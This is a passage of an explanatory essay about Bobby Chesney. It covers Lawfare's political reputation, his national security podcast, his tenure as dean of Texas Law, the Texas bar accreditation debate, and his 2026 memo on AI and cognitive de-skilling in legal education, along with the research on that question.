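During Obama's presidency, most complaints came from the left. A contributor to Balkinization (2013), a constitutional law blog, found Lawfare useful for a "moderately conservative spin" on counterterrorism law, with Vladeck's posts as the exception. That September, Vladeck and Ryan Goodman started Just Security, a competing site based at New York University. Opinio Juris' *Welcome to the Blogosphere, Just Security!* (2013) described it as the progressive counterpart to "the very conservative — though always excellent — Lawfare." When a reader objected that Lawfare was centrist by Washington standards, the reply was that "statist" might be a better word. On this account, nobody at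 Lawfare except Vladeck accepted the progressive critique of national security policy, and the site's rare criticism of Obama was nearly always that he was not tough enough.

This fairly described the site's general direction, but it fits Chesney less well, since his article that November proposed giving habeas corpus to many prisoners held abroad. Another critic, writing at emptywheel, a blog often hostile to government surveillance, said he did not always agree with the three founders but thought they had done the field "a true service."

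Wittes attracted harsher criticism than Chesney. After speaking at the NSA in 2014, he wrote a mock exposé of a "shocking" government program to collect everything on Twitter. He meant to show that the agency's opponents reacted to its name and ignored the details. Techdirt's *NSA Cheerleader Ben Wittes Takes A Written Swing At The Anti-NSA Crowd* (2014) called him an "NSA apologist" and said he was attacking straw men. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who first reported Snowden's leaks, accused Lawfare as a whole of having a courtier's mentality and of existing to justify the people in power.

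On the twentieth anniversary of the September 11 attacks, the founders answered at length in *September 11 and the History of Lawfare* (Chesney, Goldsmith and Wittes, 2021). They acknowledged that they had shared a "relatively conservative sensibility" on the legal questions that followed the attacks. Much of their early writing had defended the detention powers that Obama inherited from Bush and kept. Those powers were part of a wider framework that extended the war beyond Afghanistan, favored criminal trials over detention, and ruled out secret CIA prisons and brutal interrogation. They recalled that the Obama administration liked this work, while many advocates and scholars saw it as a more palatable version of Bush's policies.

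They did not really dispute that description. They replied that the framework had become a rough consensus between the parties, and that even their AUMF proposal, which people had once dismissed as radical, was now mainstream. This is good evidence that they understood where Washington was going, but it is a weaker answer to the advocates, who knew that both parties supported the war framework and thought both were wrong. In 2017, Chesney had said that people saw Lawfare as right of center "if only in comparison" to the academics and advocacy groups who had dominated the subject before. He was probably right that the label depended on the comparison, but someone who wanted to close Guantánamo and end the war on terror would still have found few allies on the site.

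The complaint reversed under Trump. The founders wrote in 2021 that people increasingly associated Lawfare with the left, "or, at least, with criticism of President Trump", but that it also had plenty of conservative writers who opposed him. They said no editor had ordered the change. Lawfare's writers followed the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election as closely as they had once followed Guantánamo, and many of the newer writers had no connection to the arguments of 2010.

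Goldsmith, one of Lawfare's founders, was an early critic of this turn. Two weeks after the 2016 election, in *Libertarian Panic, Unlawful Action, and the Trump Presidency*, Goldsmith (2016) warned of "libertarian panic", a phrase he borrowed from his Harvard colleague Adrian Vermeule. It means a sharp and possibly excessive reaction to a feared loss of liberty, the opposite of what can happen after a terrorist attack, when people accept security measures that later look excessive. Goldsmith said this panic was visible across the media and "on the pages of Lawfare." But in May 2017 he co-wrote a Lawfare post arguing that Trump may have violated his oath of office by reportedly giving classified intelligence to Russia.

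The conservative Capital Research Center makes its case mostly by choosing which facts to mention. On its website InfluenceWatch, the Center describes Brookings as center-left, notes how much Lawfare published about Trump and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and points out that the institute paid $129,000 a year to Alexander Vindman, the retired officer whose report of a phone call led to Trump's first impeachment. These facts help explain why a Trump supporter would not expect Lawfare to be sympathetic, but they don't show that its legal analysis was wrong.

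In *Lawfare Profile in the New York Times Magazine*, Hennessey and Wittes (2017) answered questions about Lawfare's politics by saying that the site takes no institutional positions. They said its writers disagreed about Trump and regarded people on the other side as "interlocutors, not enemies." However, a publication can have a political slant without publishing editorials, because its editors choose the writers and subjects.

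A simpler explanation for both periods is that Lawfare's writers have tended to trust the institutions where its first loyal readers, career government lawyers, work. That trust looked conservative when the left was attacking the NSA and military detention, and liberal once a Republican president was attacking the FBI and the intelligence agencies. Greenwald's complaint about courtiers is closer to this explanation than either party label is.

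The site has since shifted its focus further toward the presidency. Wittes wrote in 2025 that he had never expected it to become a place to discuss how to protect democracy "from America's own government." It now tracks lawsuits against the second Trump administration, military deployments inside the United States, and cases in which the government disobeys habeas corpus orders. In September 2026 it returned to its original subject with a series introduced in Lawfare's *25th Anniversary of 9/11*, which noted that 15 prisoners were still at Guantánamo.

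### The podcast with Steve Vladeck

The first episode of the National Security Law Podcast came out on 25 January 2017, five days after Trump first took office. Vladeck was a natural partner for Chesney because they taught at the same school but disagreed on many issues, and had already argued in print over the AUMF. Vladeck also wrote for Lawfare while helping to run Just Security, so the show brought together two groups of national security lawyers who might otherwise have read only their own side. Lawfare distributed the podcast but had no editorial control.

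On *The National Security Law Podcast*, Chesney and Vladeck had friendly arguments about the week's legal news, with plenty of joking. In an episode from spring 2024, they discussed the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, American strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, and the renewal of Section 702, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They also discussed whether a law forcing the sale of TikTok would survive a First Amendment challenge, and Texas's claim that migration could count as an "invasion" under the Constitution and give the state war powers of its own. They ended by discussing why the New York Mets were playing so badly after four games.

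Chesney also made the National Security Law Lectures, an online series, with Matthew Waxman, his co-author on the AUMF proposal. His biography on the series' website, *Bobby Chesney*, describes the podcast as weekly, which was a slight exaggeration even in its busiest years. The episode numbers imply about 228 shows by the end of 2022, or roughly 38 a year.

The podcast released only 16 episodes in 2023 and three in 2024. The spring 2024 episode came after a 100-day gap. Chesney's duties as dean probably left him much less time to prepare. Vladeck moved to Georgetown University in 2024, so the two were no longer colleagues in Austin. Episode 247, released on 7 August 2024, appears to be the last, although Lawfare's biography of Chesney still describes him as a co-host.

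## Dean of Texas Law and the debate over AI in legal education

On 10 May 2022 the university announced that Chesney would succeed Ward Farnsworth, who had led the law school for ten years and raised more than $140 million. Chesney had been associate dean throughout that time. In the UT Austin News announcement, he called the school "among the very best public law schools in the nation." By 2024 he wanted it to be the very best and to be known as the best, he told the school's communications director, Roberts, in *The Future is Built Here*. He also wanted employers to hire from the whole class instead of setting a grade cut-off.

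The law school fell in the U.S. News ranking from 14th in March 2026, according to UT Austin News' *UT To Break Ground on Dedicated Residence Hall for Law Students*, to a tie for 16th by June, according to Bloomberg Government's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026). A two-place drop is weak evidence about the teaching, but Chesney had made recognition part of the goal. The University of Texas School of Law's *Leadership* page still listed him as dean in September 2026.

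Chesney's most visible project is a residence hall across the street from the law school. He thought Austin's rising rents threatened the school's main selling point, which is that its graduates get good jobs with less debt than graduates of competing schools. In 2024 he hoped to open the building in fall 2027, charge below-market rent and house about two-thirds of the first-year class. Construction did not start until spring 2026, and the opening is now set for August 2028. The building will have 14 stories and cost an estimated $86 million, and first-year students will have priority, according to The Daily Texan's *More housing is always good* (2026). The developer, Greystar (2026), says the building will have 340 beds and the university is financing the whole project.

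One first-year student told the Daily Texan that rents had pushed her to the suburb of Cedar Park. She left home an hour and a half before her 9 a.m. classes and was still often late. Chesney told the paper that rent would include utilities and that the building would "deliver a compelling value", a vaguer promise than the one he made in 2024.

### Accreditation

In April 2025 the Supreme Court of Texas asked for comments on a rule it had followed since 1983, under which only graduates of law schools approved by the American Bar Association (ABA) could take the state's bar exam. In a letter to the justices, Chesney (2025) proposed that graduates of ABA-approved schools should always be eligible, but that graduates of other schools should sometimes be eligible too.

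Chesney complained that the ABA's accrediting council had moved from enforcing minimum standards to promoting its own idea of good education. He declined to discuss the political fights over its standards, including the one on diversity, and focused instead on a proposal from the council's standards committee to double the credits every student must earn in clinics and other practical courses, from six to twelve. Chesney was proud of his school's clinics, but the change would take up at least a quarter of a typical student's electives. He also thought that AI was about to change legal practice and that the rules should therefore leave room for cheaper and more experimental schools. Texas could judge these by a few benchmarks, such as bar passage, employment, and cost compared with salaries. He admitted that Texas had allowed a similar option before 1983 and that apparently no school had used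 it.

The deans of eight other Texas law schools defended the existing rule. Without ABA accreditation, they wrote, graduates would struggle to find work in other states and the schools' reputations would suffer, according to ABA Journal's *Deans, law school associations oppose Texas proposal to end ABA accreditation*. Their objection does not really answer Chesney's argument, because he expected existing schools to keep their accreditation, which other states and the federal student loan program require. Bar results from California, which lets graduates of schools without ABA approval take its exam, are a bigger problem for his position. In July 2024, about 73 percent of candidates from ABA-approved schools passed, compared with 24 percent from schools with only state accreditation and 13 percent from unaccredited schools. A strict bar-passage benchmark would keep weak schools out of Texas,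 but few new schools might meet it.

Josh Blackman, who teaches at one of the eight schools, thought his dean's side had made a weak case. In a post quoted by TaxProf Blog, he called Chesney's letter "a candid and realistic assessment".

The court's decision was close to Chesney's position. In January 2026 it took over approving law schools, kept every ABA-approved school on its list and promised to work out how others could apply, according to the Supreme Court of Texas' *Final Approval of Amendments to Rule 1 of the Rules Governing Admission*. The court also said it would not remove a school for losing ABA accreditation alone. Texas Law has no plans to give up its own accreditation, a spokesman said in The Daily Texan's *What does Texas Supreme Court's ABA ruling mean for UT Law?* (2026).

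### The memo of June 2026

Chesney told Roberts in 2024 that he was "excited" about AI, and described a three-part strategy of giving the school's staff AI tools, teaching students what such tools can and cannot do for lawyers, and expanding the school's research on the law of AI. On 16 June 2026 he sent his colleagues an eight-page memo on the teaching part. The strategy had the same three parts, but teaching now came first, and he had become more worried about what AI might do to students. *AI and Legal Education* (Chesney, 2026) divides the problem into skills, assessment and rigor. The memo does not discuss AI regulation or catastrophic risks from AI.

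Years of conversations with alumni and employers had convinced Chesney that the school had a duty to train its students in AI. The memo lists general topics they should learn, such as how companies build models, how to connect a model to other tools and data, what the services cost, and why users must check the output. It also lists skills specific to lawyers, which are using AI to produce checked work for at least one common legal task, justifying the choice of one tool over another, and knowing when using AI might breach a client's confidentiality or a court's rules.

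The school teaches this both in existing courses, including first-year legal research and writing, and in noncredit practical sessions that run through all three years. It was among the first to give students access to Harvey and Legora, two AI platforms built for legal work. Chesney expected to add licenses from the leading AI companies for every student, teacher and staff member that fall, partly for fairness, since some students can pay for the best models and others have to use the free versions.

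Assessment was a harder problem, because a professor who forbids AI cannot enforce the rule on work students do at home. After long discussions before the 2025–26 academic year, the faculty almost entirely stopped giving take-home exams. More professors now hold exams in class, with software that blocks everything else on the laptop, and some grade class participation or give oral exams. Chesney pointed out that an unenforceable rule does harm even if everyone obeys it, because students will suspect one another of cheating.

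Chesney had no such fix for seminar papers. Students are meant to spend months researching, drafting and revising them alone, and nobody can supervise that. Some of his colleagues have stopped trying to keep AI out and instead require students to document how they used it at each stage, grading them partly on how well they did so. Chesney thought this would satisfy some professors but not those who want the student to do the writing. He asked anyone assigning a paper in the coming year to think about the problem and share any solution.

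### From shortcuts to Socratic teaching

The memo's section on rigor deals with cognitive de-skilling, which means losing a mental ability, or never acquiring it, because a technology does the work instead. Chesney traced the worry back to Plato's *Phaedrus* and granted that losing some skills does no harm. In the 1990s he had learned to use printed volumes to check whether later cases had undermined a court decision, and he didn't think today's students needed to learn this. He also thought AI could help students study by writing practice exams in a particular professor's style, or by acting as a patient tutor that asks questions instead of supplying answers.

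But AI can also do the reading for a class, and law school exists largely to teach students to work through difficult cases. Students have always had shortcuts, such as commercial summaries and classmates' notes. Chesney thought AI would tempt more of them more often, because it is private and always available, covers nearly everything, and answers follow-up questions. He said he hoped he was wrong.

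The school could tell students to do the hard work themselves, but Chesney expected that to have limited effect. His main proposal was more Socratic teaching, in which the professor questions individual students at length, and he wanted the student who is answering to stay off the screen. If professors cannot keep AI out of work done at home, class is the only place where they can be certain that a student is thinking without it. That makes class time more valuable, and a lecture or a few easy questions would waste it. He admitted that his own teaching would have room for improvement if he were still in the classroom.

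One gap in this argument is that Socratic questioning challenges only one student at a time, while the others can listen or stop paying attention. It could still help the whole class indirectly, since anyone who might be called on has a reason to prepare. But if an AI summary is enough to get through the questioning, students can still take that shortcut.

Bloomberg's headline writers overstated what Chesney did when they wrote that the school had altered its AI policy. In the memo, he reported changes the faculty had already made and asked professors to think about their assignments and teaching. He told Bloomberg that the approach was "not top-down in the sense of mandating one-size-fits-all."

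### Stricter schools and a skeptical reader

Other leading schools have imposed rules restricting AI. At Berkeley, a policy that took effect in summer 2026 forbids students to use AI to outline, draft, revise or translate work submitted for credit, according to Bloomberg. Columbia has banned generative AI from exams and graded papers since August 2025, even when students document their use. Columbia's rule would not allow the approach of the Texas professors who grade students on how well they use AI.

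Chicago's policy has more in common with Chesney's thinking. In July 2026 the University of Chicago Law School (2026) announced a one-year pilot banning laptops, tablets and phones from all core first-year classes, with exceptions for disabilities, designated note-takers and some class activities. Exams in those courses take place in class without internet access, and the school promised to keep emphasizing Socratic teaching. The school said it was starting with first-years because they are the least able to judge the quality of AI output. It still teaches them to use AI in legal research and writing. TaxProf Blog, which covers American legal education, called Chesney's memo the closest parallel. The memo describes nearly the same problem, but Chesney left the remedy to each professor, while Chicago made it compulsory for every first-year section.

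Seth Chandler, a law professor in Houston, praised the memo. TaxProf Blog's *UT Law on AI* quoted a fan, apparently Chandler, who thought no law school had written anything as "thorough, serious, and clear-eyed" about AI. In TaxProf Blog's *Legal Education Existentialism, No. 1*, another contributor found the memo sensible but thought Chesney was avoiding the problem. His list of what good lawyers will still need, such as judgment, discernment and live persuasion, sounded to the contributor like the ambitions of twentieth-century law schools. AI might threaten the whole system of training lawyers, the contributor argued, in which case adapting it would not be enough.

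Chandler did not say in the post what Chesney should have proposed instead, but did identify an assumption behind the proposal, that AI cannot supply these abilities itself. Chandler thought this assumption was probably right, "at least for 2026", but a student who started that fall will graduate in 2029.

### Does AI weaken later work?

Chesney's case depends on the claims that using AI leaves students worse at working without it and that questioning them in class repairs the damage. Julian Nyarko, who co-chairs Stanford Law School's AI initiative, told Bloomberg that randomized trials conflict on the first claim. He cited a Cornell study that found harm and a Minnesota study that did not.

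Nyarko seems to have had in mind a result from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), although none of the five researchers works at Cornell. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 percent of these, compared with 74 percent in the control group, and skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent.

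That comparison was flawed because the researchers had dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and weak participants with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. A second experiment, which screened people before anyone got AI, found a smaller gap, 71 percent versus 77 percent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third used reading questions from SAT practice tests, which are closer to what law students do. The AI group answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent for the control group.

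In the second experiment, 61 percent of participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. That group later solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints did about as well as the control group. This fits Chesney's prediction about temptation, but the participants had little reason to resist it. They were paid a few dollars for about 15 minutes of arithmetic and did not need to learn it. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately, so the study cannot show whether the effect lasts until the next day or through law school.

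The Minnesota study is much closer to Chesney's subject. Four professors there gave about 100 second- and third-year law students an unfamiliar problem about restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to help turn five sources into a memo on the law, and the others worked without AI. Both groups then took a closed-book quiz and wrote a second memo applying the law to a client's case, all without AI. The students who had used AI did 50 to 70 percent better on the first memo, according to the University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, and also did better on the second.

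The professors had predicted the opposite. Daniel Schwarcz, one of the four, explained in the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that AI had helped students understand the rules better, and that they used this understanding in the next task. When the researchers controlled for the quality of the first memo, the later advantage disappeared.

Another possible explanation is that the students who had used AI wrote better second memos because they had better first memos to work from, without understanding the law any better. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, a post by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. The closed-book quiz is a better test of what they had learned, and it showed no harm. The study is therefore good evidence that AI does no immediate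 damage, but weaker evidence that it makes students better at reasoning on their own.

In the last task, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with AI. Weak memos improved, but strong ones often got worse. Schwarcz suspected that tired students had accepted changes that blurred what they meant.

The two results conflict less than Nyarko's summary suggests, because the participants used AI differently. Liu's assistant gave complete answers on request. The Minnesota students were told to read the sources, check the AI's work against them and ask follow-up questions. Chesney worries about a student alone at midnight with 60 pages to read, who may behave more like Liu's participants. Schwarcz seems to share this worry. He bans AI for his own first-year students because nobody yet has data on its long-term effect on legal skills.

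Neither study tested the second claim, that Socratic teaching repairs the damage. Chicago's pilot will not settle it either, because the new rules cover all first-year sections and leave no comparison group. Daniel Linna, who directs law and technology initiatives at Northwestern's law school, agreed that de-skilling is a real problem but doubted Chesney's remedy. He told Bloomberg that a professor might call on a student "one, two, or maybe three times" in a course. He wanted law schools to build AI tutors that could give every student unlimited practice.

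A large trial in high-school mathematics gives his idea some support. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during practice. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that those students did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without GPT-4. The trial also included a version designed to guide students toward the answer, which Liu and colleagues note reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. But a tutor at home cannot give Chesney the certainty he wants, because a student who finds it too demanding can open another chatbot.

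Texas Law is already trying something similar to Linna's idea, though for a narrower purpose. It works with rubi, a company whose online training introduces students to transactional practice, which covers contracts and business deals. More than 300 students took part in 2025–26, and every first-year student got access automatically the following year, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Texas Law Students Benefiting From rubi* (2026). Students are also getting early access to the company's AI Mentor, which gives real-time advice on legal and career questions.
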